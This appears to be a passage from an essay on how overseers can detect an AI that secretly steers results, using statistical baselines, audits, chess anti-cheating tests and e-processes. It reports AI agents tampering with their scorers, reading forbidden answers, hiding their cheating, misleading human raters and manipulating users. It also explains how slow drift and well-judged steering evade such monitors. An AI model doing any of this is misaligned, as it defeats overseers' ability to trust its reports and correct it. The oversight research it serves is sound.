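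The comparison groups make this convincing. Any class picked for an extraordinary score probably had some good luck, and will tend to do worse the second time even if nobody cheated. This regression to the mean should also have lowered the scores of the honest classes with large gains, but those held up. The random classes rule out a harder retest, or pupils taking it less seriously, as the explanation. This is better evidence than the poker or Madoff cases provide, because the researchers named the suspects before seeing the new results.

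### Benford's law

Investigators who have only a column of numbers, with no odds, peers or past record to compare it with, may use Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit will come first in many naturally occurring datasets. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent figures often spread the first digits too evenly. If the AI in the roads department kept splitting orders to stay just below a $10,000 signature limit, far too many invoice amounts would begin with 9.

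Benford's law is a weak baseline, and a departure from it is at most a reason to look more closely. The law works best for figures that range over several powers of ten, and many honest figures don't. Suppose a candidate wins between 40% and 70% of the vote in polling districts of about 1,000 people. Nearly all the totals will begin with 4, 5 or 6, which breaks the law without any fraud. Fraudulent figures can also fit the law. Adding 9% to every invoice leaves the pattern of first digits almost unchanged, and a forger who has heard of the law can invent figures that follow it.

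### Withholding the advice at random

An overseer who uses an AI's advice can measure a baseline directly with a randomised holdout, in which staff decide a randomly chosen share of cases without seeing the advice. Because the choice is random, these cases and the rest should be alike on average in everything except the advice. The overseer does not need a model of the AI, or even similar systems to compare it with.

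The cost is mainly in numbers. Suppose staff succeed in 50% of cases without the AI, and its advice secretly lowers this to 45%. The overseer wants a 5% false alarm rate, counting differences in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The standard approximation for the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate, 0.84 from the detection power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.50 and 0.45 this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases in each group. The gap is squared, so halving it to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 6,260. A one-point gap takes about 39,000.

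Few organisations would withhold useful advice half the time. If the AI is honest and raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, withholding its advice in 1,560 cases means about 78 fewer successes. Withholding it in only a tenth of cases is easier to accept, but detecting the fall to 45% then takes about 870 cases without advice and 7,830 with it, nearly three times as many in total. A department that decides ten cases a day would need well over two years.

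A holdout also shows only how things go without the AI, while steering has to be measured against how they would go with an honest AI. If unaided staff succeed 50% of the time, honest advice would raise that to 60%, and the AI's advice raises it to 52%, then the AI looks helpful compared with the holdout. It could take most of the benefit it creates and still pass the test. This seems to me the most important limit on the method, and adding more cases doesn't remove it.

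Two practical problems can also make the AI look better than it is. If it books the best repair crews for the jobs it advises on, the other jobs get worse crews. Staff who have relied on it for years may lose the skill to decide without it, which lowers the success rate it is compared against.

### Where no baseline exists

For some decisions, none of these sources is available. A country that asks an AI how to respond to an invasion will see only one result, because nobody can rerun the war with different advice. It could compare the result with past wars, but historians would disagree about which wars were similar, so the answer would depend on which historians it asked.

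It is also hard to estimate how an honest system would perform on new research. If an AI spends six months on an unsolved problem and makes no progress, it is hard to tell whether the problem is very difficult or the AI is holding back, because nobody knows how long an honest system would have taken. A record of earlier problems helps only if the new one is similarly difficult, and researchers usually learn how difficult a problem is by solving it.

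Other outcomes arrive too late. A pension fund could randomise an AI's advice on 30-year investments, but it would have replaced the AI many times before the results came in. The usual remedy is an early indicator, such as returns after one year, but an opponent can do well on the indicator while steering the later result, much as Madoff's clients received reassuring figures every month.

### When the baseline moves

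Prices, technology and customers change, so overseers like to update their baselines with recent results. The trouble is that the opponent produces those results.

Suppose the roads department compares each month's cost per kilometre with the average of the previous twelve months, and raises an alarm if the cost is more than 5% higher. The AI raises costs by 0.5% a month. Each month's cost is then about 3.3% above the moving average, so the alarm never sounds, and after three years the department is paying 20% more. The baseline rises along with the costs, so the alarm will stay silent for as long as the AI keeps raising them at this rate. A longer averaging period would catch this rise but could still miss a slower one.

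The department could instead freeze the baseline at the costs it paid before the AI arrived. That catches slow steering but also raises an alarm whenever the price of asphalt goes up. Comparison with other cities is better, because their costs follow the price of asphalt too. But if all those cities use the same AI, their costs may rise together and the comparison will miss the increase. A small permanent holdout of cases that staff handle without the AI would avoid this, as long as the staff kept their skills and the AI could not influence those cases.

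A baseline can also be wrong from the start. When UltimateBet's new owner bought the site in October 2006, the cheating had been going on for more than three years. If the owner had used the site's existing records to define normal play, the baseline would have included the cheaters' winnings.

### The frauds nobody caught

We know about all these cases because somebody noticed something, so they are a biased sample. An outcome test that catches only the crudest tenth of frauds will still have an impressive list of successes, because nobody can list the frauds it missed.

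The poker cheats were crude. Ravitch told the Post that if Potripper had lost a few hands, nobody would have suspected anything. Witteles thought that Greycat might have escaped notice if Greycat hadn't taunted him, and warned that more careful cheats might still be at work on other sites. Madoff was careless too. Markopolos says that his first five-minute check would not have caught Madoff if Madoff had claimed to own the whole S&P 100 index rather than 30 to 35 of its stocks. The outcome evidence did not stop Madoff. He confessed in December 2008, after the financial crisis had left him without enough money to repay investors, and Markopolos told Congress that the SEC would never have caught him.

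Jacob and Levitt allow for this bias by calling their estimate a minimum. The estimate would probably have missed a teacher who corrected a few scattered answers on each sheet. To find out how much an alarm misses, an overseer has to examine a random sample of the cases in which it stayed silent. The Chicago retest included random classrooms, but if 5% of classes cheat, twenty random classes will contain only one that cheats on average. Measuring the miss rate properly would have meant retesting hundreds of classes that nobody had reason to suspect.

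## Keeping the measurement out of the opponent's hands

An overseer who compares results with a baseline assumes that the records are accurate. An opponent that can alter them can take what it likes and report figures that match the baseline. The z-score then stays near zero, and more data only makes the overseer more confident that nothing is wrong. The roads department runs this risk because its AI keeps the accounts.

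The opponent can also influence the person who reads the records, without altering the records themselves. If the result that counts is somebody's opinion, such as a customer's rating or a manager's approval, the opponent can get a good result just by being convincing. Judgement is much harder to protect than records, for which overseers have some good safeguards.

### The diamond and the cameras

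*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the now-standard thought experiment about falsified records. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report and used the example again in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and the owner chooses between security plans using an AI that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. Under one plan the diamond stays put, and under another a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. The footage is the same either way, so an owner who judges plans by the footage has no reason to prefer the first.

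More sensors would make the theft harder. A scale under the diamond would catch a fake of the wrong weight, but a well-prepared thief would bring one of the right weight. In ARC's extreme case, the replica is perfect down to the position of each atom, and no sensor could tell the difference. Real thieves have limited means, so extra sensors are still worth buying. An AI that predicts the pictures correctly may well have inferred that the theft will happen, and the owner would like to extract that information. ARC proposes looking for anomalies in how the AI arrives at its prediction.

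*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI manipulating several measurements so that a bad outcome looks like a good one. The paper turns the vault into thousands of short programs. In each, the vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" run code that may change the list. Three checks then measure the contents' hardness and shine and look for the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's code has already made sure the other two checks will pass, so all three come back positive.

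### Wirecard's confirmation letters

Auditors guard against false accounts by asking an outside party to confirm that the money exists. The examiners who investigated Madoff never did this properly. The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2020 showed that confirmation fails if the company has influence over the outside party.

The director of a small Singapore accounting firm issued 13 letters between March 2016 and April 2018, falsely stating that his firm held more than €1.1 billion of Wirecard's money in trust. In January 2026, a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and a businessman who had instigated five of the letters to six and a half years, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). Both men said they would appeal. The Week's *Indian-origin Singaporean sentenced to 10 yrs in connection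 with Wirecard AG fraud* (2026) reports that they had taken instructions from senior Wirecard executives.

In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, said it could not confirm €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in trust accounts. This was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet, according to ABS-CBN's *Wirecard slumps 40 percent as search for missing billions turns to Philippines*. Two Philippine banks said Wirecard was not a client and that documents linking it to them were fake. The country's central bank said none of the missing cash had entered the Philippine financial system, Fortune (2020) reported.

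Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is on trial in Munich. He says that the Asian business behind the money was real and that others stole the proceeds. In September 2026 the presiding judge said that the court had found no sign that the business existed (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*). The court expects to give its verdict on 14 January 2027 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wirecard*, 2026).

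The accounts agreed with the letters, but the same people were behind both, so the agreement was no evidence that the accounts were true. A fourteenth letter would not have changed that. The fraud was exposed once the auditor asked banks that had no reason to lie. For the same reason, the roads department should not let its AI choose the firm that inspects the roads.

### Audits that ignore the machine

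Computers count most ballots in the United States, and a bug or a hacker could make them report the wrong winner. In 2008 Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced what are now called risk-limiting audits, which check the result without relying on the computers. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye. They stop when they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the computer's. The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that a wrong result will survive the audit. Nobody has to examine the software or decide whether an error was deliberate.

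Suppose the computer reports that a candidate beat her only rival by 55% to 45%. In one common version of the audit, officials start with a score of 1. For each ballot they draw, they multiply the score by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) if the ballot is for the reported winner and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) if it is for the reported loser. They stop if the score reaches 20. If the race was actually a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally common and the expected score stays at 1. A score that can't go below zero and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is smaller. Stopping at 20 therefore gives a risk limit of 5%.

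When the reported result is correct, the average number of ballots needed is roughly

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

where m is the margin as a share of the votes. For a 10-point margin and a 5% risk limit, this is 2 × 3.00 / 0.01, or about 600 ballots. The number is almost the same for a small city as for a whole country, but a 1-point margin takes about 60,000.

If the machines keep a record of how they read each ballot, officials can do much better by comparing those records with the paper. Each ballot switched from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes, so to turn a loss into a 10-point win, the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. If they did, the chance of drawing 59 ballots at random without finding a misread one is at most 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. Officials can therefore stop the audit if the first 59 ballots all match.

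This is the best case I know of for judging by outcomes alone. The guarantee holds however clever the hacker is, because officials check the paper ballots rather than relying on the software the hacker attacked. They also choose the ballots at random after the machines have reported their results, so nobody can know in advance which ones to avoid tampering with.

The guarantee covers only who won. A hacker who moves the margin from 8 points to 10 will usually pass the audit. That does little harm in an election, but a roads department would need a stronger guarantee, because it loses money on every inflated invoice. The guarantee also depends on the paper ballots being correct. Some polling places use touchscreen machines that print the ballot for the voter, and a hacked machine could print the wrong name, which the audit would then count as the voter's choice. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious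 Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. When nobody prompted the voters to check, fewer than 7% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

An overseer in another field needs an equivalent of the paper ballot, evidence of the outcome that the opponent cannot falsify. The roads department could get payment records directly from its bank, and send its own inspectors to drill into randomly chosen stretches of road and measure the asphalt. The department should choose the stretches after the work is finished, or the AI could order good asphalt only where it expects the inspectors to drill.

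### AI agents and their own scores

Roger and colleagues had to write their examples of tampering by hand, but AI agents now produce real ones. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve small machine-learning systems and left the program that calculated the score in a folder the agents could edit. The agents changed the program in about half of the runs, though nobody had told them to, and the reported scores were often higher than the true ones. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy kept outside the folder, tampering never succeeded, but the runs took 25–31% longer. The agents ran on small models, and the researchers counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt to tamper, so some of the edits may have been innocent.

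Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripted attacks that read the test answers during training. These attacks succeeded every time when only the scoring program was protected, and the researchers stopped them only by blocking access to the answers as well.

Larger models also look for answers they are not supposed to see. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks and left clues pointing to a shortcut. For example, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken by looking at it, while a file elsewhere on the computer held the coordinates. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Mostly, the agents read forbidden material and didn't alter the scoring, but a score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well an agent can do the task. Reminding the agents to do their own work often reduced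 the cheating but didn't reliably prevent it.

Cheating on this scale can make a measurement useless. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted runs with detected cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

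UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it. Models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their visible reasoning. In one test that was impossible because of a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Staff read transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of the published results. They know of no case that slipped through, but the institute recognises that it cannot rule out undetected cheating.

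These evaluators cannot trust a score until a person or another AI has checked how the model got it, which is a reason not to rely on results alone. A scorer the agent can't reach reduces the need to read transcripts, but only for the kinds of interference its designers anticipated. The problem may grow in agents that improve their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that one round's tampering can carry over into the next.

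### A judge who is never surprised

An opponent can steer an overseer's judgement without falsifying anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to give correct verdicts, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the findings truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

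If the prosecutor did not investigate, the judge would acquit everyone. After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imprecise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it produces incriminating findings against all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. The judge correctly infers that an incriminating finding means a 50% chance of guilt and convicts all 60 defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

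Suppose the judge later learns who was guilty and checks whether those beliefs were calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a probability of 50% happened half the time. Of the 60 defendants given a 50% chance of guilt, 30 were guilty, and none of the 40 given a 0% chance were. The average belief was 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, which matches the true rate of guilt. The beliefs were all calibrated, so comparing them with outcomes will never show the judge anything surprising, even over many cases.

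A randomised holdout would also show nothing wrong. With the prosecutor's help, the judge reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals). The judge would also get 70 right by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. The investigation could have made all 100 verdicts correct, but the prosecutor designed it to help only the prosecution.

Calibration does limit the manipulation. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least q, and the beliefs are calibrated, the prosecutor can win at most 30%/q of cases. Raising q from 50% to 90% cuts the maximum conviction rate from 60% to about 33%. But a higher threshold also lets more guilty people go free when an honest investigator's evidence is only fairly good.

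The judge might also notice that the incriminating evidence is always just strong enough to convict, like the invoices that fall just below the limit for a human signature. This is only a hint, since some crimes are hard to prove. A prosecutor could also hide the pattern by making some cases stronger than necessary, though each case made stronger would leave fewer innocent people to convict.

Most overseers are in a worse position than this judge. They don't know how the AI chose what to tell them, and they often never learn the right answer, so they can't check their calibration.

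### Beliefs that drift

An overseer who never learns the truth can still check how their own beliefs change. If you know that talking to an adviser will leave you more favourable to a project, you should already be more favourable before the conversation. New evidence may raise or lower the probability a rational person gives to a claim, but the expected change is always zero. So an overseer could write down a probability before and after each conversation with the AI. If the changes keep going in one direction on average, something is wrong.

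Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement in a series of beliefs by adding up the squared changes. They measure the uncertainty in a belief b as b(1 − b), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If a belief changes from b to b′, and b′ equals b on average, then the average of (b′ − b)² and the average fall in uncertainty both equal the average of b′² minus b².

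Someone whose belief goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back again has a movement of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, but ends up as uncertain as before. One such series could be bad luck, but if it happens on question after question, the person is overreacting to what they hear. This test can detect beliefs that swing too much in both directions, which a check for average drift would miss.

The prosecutor passes both tests, however. The judge starts at 30% and goes to 50% in six cases out of ten and to zero in the other four. The average change is zero. The average movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which matches the fall in uncertainty from 0.21 to an average of 0.15. The tests detect errors in how the overseer learns, so they can catch an opponent that exploits such errors, for example by presenting only favourable evidence to someone who forgets that unfavourable evidence may exist,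 but not an opponent that steers a perfectly rational judge.

An alarm also doesn't show who is at fault. If a manager habitually underestimates costs, honest advice will keep pushing the estimates up. People who report their beliefs carelessly add changes that the adviser didn't cause. To look for drift, the overseer also has to know which direction would suit the opponent, because an AI that argues for one supplier on Monday and against it on Friday may produce an average change of zero.

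Detecting a small drift takes many questions. Suppose the change in the overseer's beliefs over a conversation has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and the AI shifts those beliefs by an average of 2 points in its own favour. With the same error rates as in the holdout calculation, the overseer needs 7.84 × (15/2)², or about 440, independent questions to detect the shift.

### Experiments on people

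Real people are easier to steer than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, and a model can learn to mislead them without anybody intending it. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. Among other things, the model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

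The models in that study were small, but newer ones are still sycophantic. In *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave with and without information about what the user believed or had invested in. All nine models shifted their estimates toward the user's views or interests, by between 9% and 35% of the distance available. An overseer who asks such a model for a second opinion may get an answer that partly repeats their own.

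*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of deliberate steering with 233 people. Each participant worked through three hypothetical decisions, either about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first was neutral and tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of pushing a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics.

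| Decisions in which people switched (%) | Neutral | Manipulative | With tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Money: to the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

The increases in harmful switches are fairly large. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, is between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, so a hidden aim was enough to shift them. Even the neutral agent's users sometimes switched to a harmful option, which makes one bad decision after a conversation with an AI weak evidence of manipulation.

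Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent called it helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people with the plain manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29% of those whose agent used tactics. In the emotional scenarios, under 10% of each group did. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about hidden motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

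Other AI systems could watch for manipulation on people's behalf, but they have been unreliable so far. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, had language models play both the users and the assistants. Their detector almost never accused an honest assistant, but missed 73% of the malicious ones. Asking it for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no cut the misses to 20%. Assistants that planned their approach got lower manipulation scores and met less resistance from the simulated users. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, made models express hidden agendas quite openly to give detectors the best possible chance. The detectors still failed under realistic conditions in which manipulation is rare, and using more capable models as judges did not fix this.

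Counting outcomes would have worked much better in Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios. The rates of harmful switches were 61.4% and 28.3%, and by the holdout formula, detecting that difference takes about 32 decisions in each group, assuming they are independent. An overseer with that much data would probably catch an agent that most of its users considered helpful. But the researchers could count harmful switches because they had decided beforehand which options were harmful. Someone who asks an AI how to handle a quarrel with a friend has no such list and may never find out whether the advice was bad.

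## Setting the alarm and judging what it proves

An overseer with a baseline and trustworthy records must still decide how unusual a result has to be to justify action. Chess officials have unusually exact rules for this. A free phone program plays far better than any human, so a player who secretly consults one can beat much stronger opponents, and an arbiter is rarely good enough at chess to detect the cheating from the moves. FIDE, the international chess federation, relies on a statistical test by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong chess player.

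The test uses behaviour-level evidence, since it is based on moves rather than results. But you can run it without understanding why a move is good or how the player obtained it. The same reasoning about alarms applies to wins, costs or error rates.

### From a rating to a z-score

Regan (2013) explains in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* why it does not work to punish everyone who chooses the computer's favourite move more than a fixed share of the time, say 70%. Stronger players agree with the computer more often. He expected a match rate of about 58% from a player with an Elo rating of 2800, which only the world's best reach, and 46% from one rated 2000, a strong club player. The match rate also depends on the positions a player faces. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, but Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, 61.6%, and Karpov the lowest,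 49.9%. Given the positions they faced, Regan's model predicted 56.8% for Tal and only 51.0% for Karpov, so Karpov's low rate did not mean he had played badly.

The model makes such predictions in four steps:

1. A chess program evaluates the possible moves in every position.
2. The player's rating determines three numbers, which describe strategic judgement, consistency in tactical complications and depth of thinking.
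3. The model combines these numbers with the program's evaluations to give every legal move a probability.
4. Adding up the probabilities of the program's first choices gives the expected number of matches.

In the third step, the model calculates the probability of an inferior move by raising the probability of the best move to a power. Suppose a position has one best move and two equally inferior ones. If a player's exponent is 2, the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. A stronger player's exponent might be 4, which raises the chance of the best move to about 65%. Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) stresses that the model contains no knowledge of chess beyond the program's evaluations.

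Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the z-score for matching as

z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where rᵢ is the predicted chance of a match in position i, and mᵢ is 1 if the player's move matched and 0 if it didn't. If a player faces 400 positions with a 50% chance of a match in each, the expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so 240 matches give a z-score of 4. The same 60% match rate over 100 positions gives only 2. Regan then lowers the score by 10–15%, because moves within a game are not fully independent. He also runs two related tests, one that accepts any move tied for best and one that measures the average size of the player's errors, and combines all three into a single z-score.

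Regan can also run the model in reverse to find the rating that best explains a set of moves, which he calls the Intrinsic Performance Rating. It shows how well someone played, while the z-score shows how surprising that is. A player rated 2400 may have an intrinsic rating of 2750 over two games without a high z-score, because two games contain too few moves. Regan warns that the measure may give too much credit for accuracy and too little for setting the opponent difficult problems.

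### Screening and the full test

In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan tells arbiters how to use the system in two stages. The first, screening, takes about an hour after the games finish. It scores every player on a scale based on 100 coin tosses, where 50 is normal for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. An honest player scores 65 or more about once in 750 times, and 70 or more about once in 30,000. The second stage, the full test, takes hours per game.

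Screening compares players with broad averages, so a player whose positions had obvious best moves can score high without cheating. The full test takes the positions into account, and it often brings a screening score above 65 back into the normal range. Only the full test can support a verdict. Regan reports screening results on a different scale so that nobody mistakes them for a verdict, and he has resisted making full results available instantly at tournaments because he wants to discourage hasty judgements.

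A fixed procedure also protects players from their accusers. Someone who suspects cheating may run a chess program on a game and count a match whenever the program briefly prefers the player's move, or pick out the one stretch of the game that matches best. The screening program instead runs for a set time and covers the whole game, by default turns 9 to 60. If the score is below 60 and the accuser has no other evidence, Regan suggests that the arbiter may dismiss the complaint.

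Screening sometimes reveals an innocent explanation for a surprising result. When a player beats several people rated over 300 points higher, the reports often show that those opponents made more mistakes than usual. In 2023 Regan found a screening score of 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who took only 4 points from 9 games, fewer than a cheat would normally hope for.

### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since 18 November 2024, set three thresholds for the z-score.

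| Use of the statistics | Minimum z | How often an honest player scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| In support of other evidence | 2.50 | 1 time in 161 |
| Alone, online | 4.25 | almost 1 in 100,000 |
| Alone, in person | 5.00 | almost 1 in 3.5 million |

The decisions FIDE (2026) published up to September include no change to these thresholds, though FIDE (2025) updated its separate fair-play definitions in December.

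If a player's z-score is above the threshold for acting on statistics alone, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and if it brings a case, the player has to prove otherwise. But FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if its only ground is that someone is playing too well for their rating. Although a z-score of 5 also shows only that someone played too well, the statistical test has a known false alarm rate, unlike an opponent's suspicion.

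In an ordinary investigation, a panel of up to three people considers physical evidence, witnesses' observations and the statistics, and may ask grandmasters for an opinion. The accused can respond before the panel reports, unless the panel unanimously dismisses the case. Time reported that, as of autumn 2022, FIDE had never punished a player on statistics alone.

### How likely a flagged player is to be guilty

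About one in 31,574 honest performances produces a z-score of 4 or more, according to Regan (2022) in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. Officials need to know how likely a player with such a score is to be honest, which also depends on how common cheating is. The odds of guilt are therefore not simply 31,573 to 1. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and one in 50 to 100 online.

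FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player performances a year. If one player in 10,000 cheats, about 10 of these performances are dishonest. Suppose the test catches half of them, which makes 5. The other 99,990 performances produce about 3 false alarms (99,990/31,574 = 3.2). So about 5 of every 8 flagged players are guilty:

P(cheated | z ≥ 4) = (0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999/31,574) ≈ 61%

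Even 61% overstates the probability that a player with a score of exactly 4 has cheated, because it is an average that includes players with much higher scores. If cheats' scores follow a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the probability is only about 23% at a score of exactly 4 and about 94% at exactly 5.

This helps explain FIDE's threshold for in-person games. Under the same assumptions, if the limit is raised from 4 to 5, about 98% of flagged players are guilty, but the test catches 16% of cheats instead of half. Online, where perhaps 2% of players cheat, more than 99% of flagged players are guilty even with a limit of 4.

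With a fixed threshold, the probability that a flagged player is guilty depends on what share of cheats the test catches. Regan argues otherwise in his 2022 talk, on the grounds that a test that seldom flags cheats will seldom flag honest players either. But a fixed threshold flags 1 in 31,574 honest performances however few cheats exceed it. If the test in the example caught only a tenth of cheats, it would flag one cheat and three honest players a year, and the probability of guilt would fall from 61% to 24%. An overseer therefore needs some estimate of detection power to interpret an alarm, which is difficult to get when nobody can follow the opponent's strategy.

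The base rate is even harder to estimate for an AI system. FIDE can draw on years of cases, while a department with one AI may have no record of how often such systems steer. Two reasonable people who agree on every number in the test could still start from base rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. After an alarm at the level in the example, the first would be more than 99% sure of steering and the second 61% sure, so they might disagree about what to do.

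### Testing many players, or one player many times

In an open tournament with 500 honest players, about ten will have z-scores above 2.05. Anyone who judges the highest score as if no other player had been tested will conclude that someone cheated at every large tournament. Regan calls this the look-elsewhere effect. The calculation above already allows for it, since testing twice as many players doubles both true and false alarms and leaves their ratio unchanged.

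A more awkward problem arises when officials can choose what counts as suspicious. In one of Regan's cases, a player with a z-score of 3.29, which occurs about once in 2,000 times, was wearing a heavy sweater in hot June weather. If at most 10 players a year dress like that, an innocent one will combine the sweater with such a score about once in 200 years. But if officials have a list of ten such oddities, they will meet an innocent match every 20 years. The list in a suspicious official's head may be much longer, and nobody wrote it down in advance. (Regan's later model and further games gave the sweater wearer a score above 6.)

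Officials can also raise too many false alarms by testing the same player again after every round. Suppose an overseer sets a 5% false alarm rate for each check and acts the first time the score crosses the limit. Checking the accumulated data at five equally spaced times raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14%. With ten checks it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. An overseer who never stops checking will eventually accuse every honest opponent. The receiver in the ultimatum game had the same problem.

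### Betting against honesty

An e-process is a running evidence score that an overseer can check at any time without raising the false alarm rate. It is the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the opponent is dishonest, at odds that would be fair if the opponent were honest. The score in the ballot audit is one example.

The audit's 5% risk limit came from Ville's inequality. If the opponent is honest, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so an overseer can sound the alarm when it does. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and plans to quit on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were more than 1 in 20, the gambler would leave with more than $1 on average, which can't happen in a fair game.

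Against a steering opponent, the capital should grow. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x under honest behaviour and q(x) its probability under steering. A gambler who knows both does best, in the long run, by multiplying the capital by q(x)/p(x) after each outcome. The average growth of its logarithm per outcome is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

D = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The capital has to grow by a factor of 1/α, so the expected time to an alarm is about ln(1/α)/D. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, D = 0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020. With α at 5%, the alarm takes about 3.00/0.020 = 150 tosses. For the 52% coin, D is only 0.0008, and the alarm takes about 3,700 tosses.

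This assumes that the gambler knows how the coin is biased, but an overseer who cannot follow the opponent's strategy usually lacks the equivalent knowledge. A gambler who bets as if the coin landed heads 60% of the time will slowly go broke against the 52% coin, even though that coin is biased too. The gambler can avoid this by dividing the dollar among several guesses. If the dollar is split into ten equal parts, each bet on a different bias, the total is sure to reach $20 by the time the ten cents bet on the right guess has grown 200-fold. For the 60% coin this takes about 260 tosses instead of 150. So an overseer can manage without knowing the strategy by collecting a fairly modest amount of extra data, provided that one of the guesses is close to what the opponent actually does to the results.

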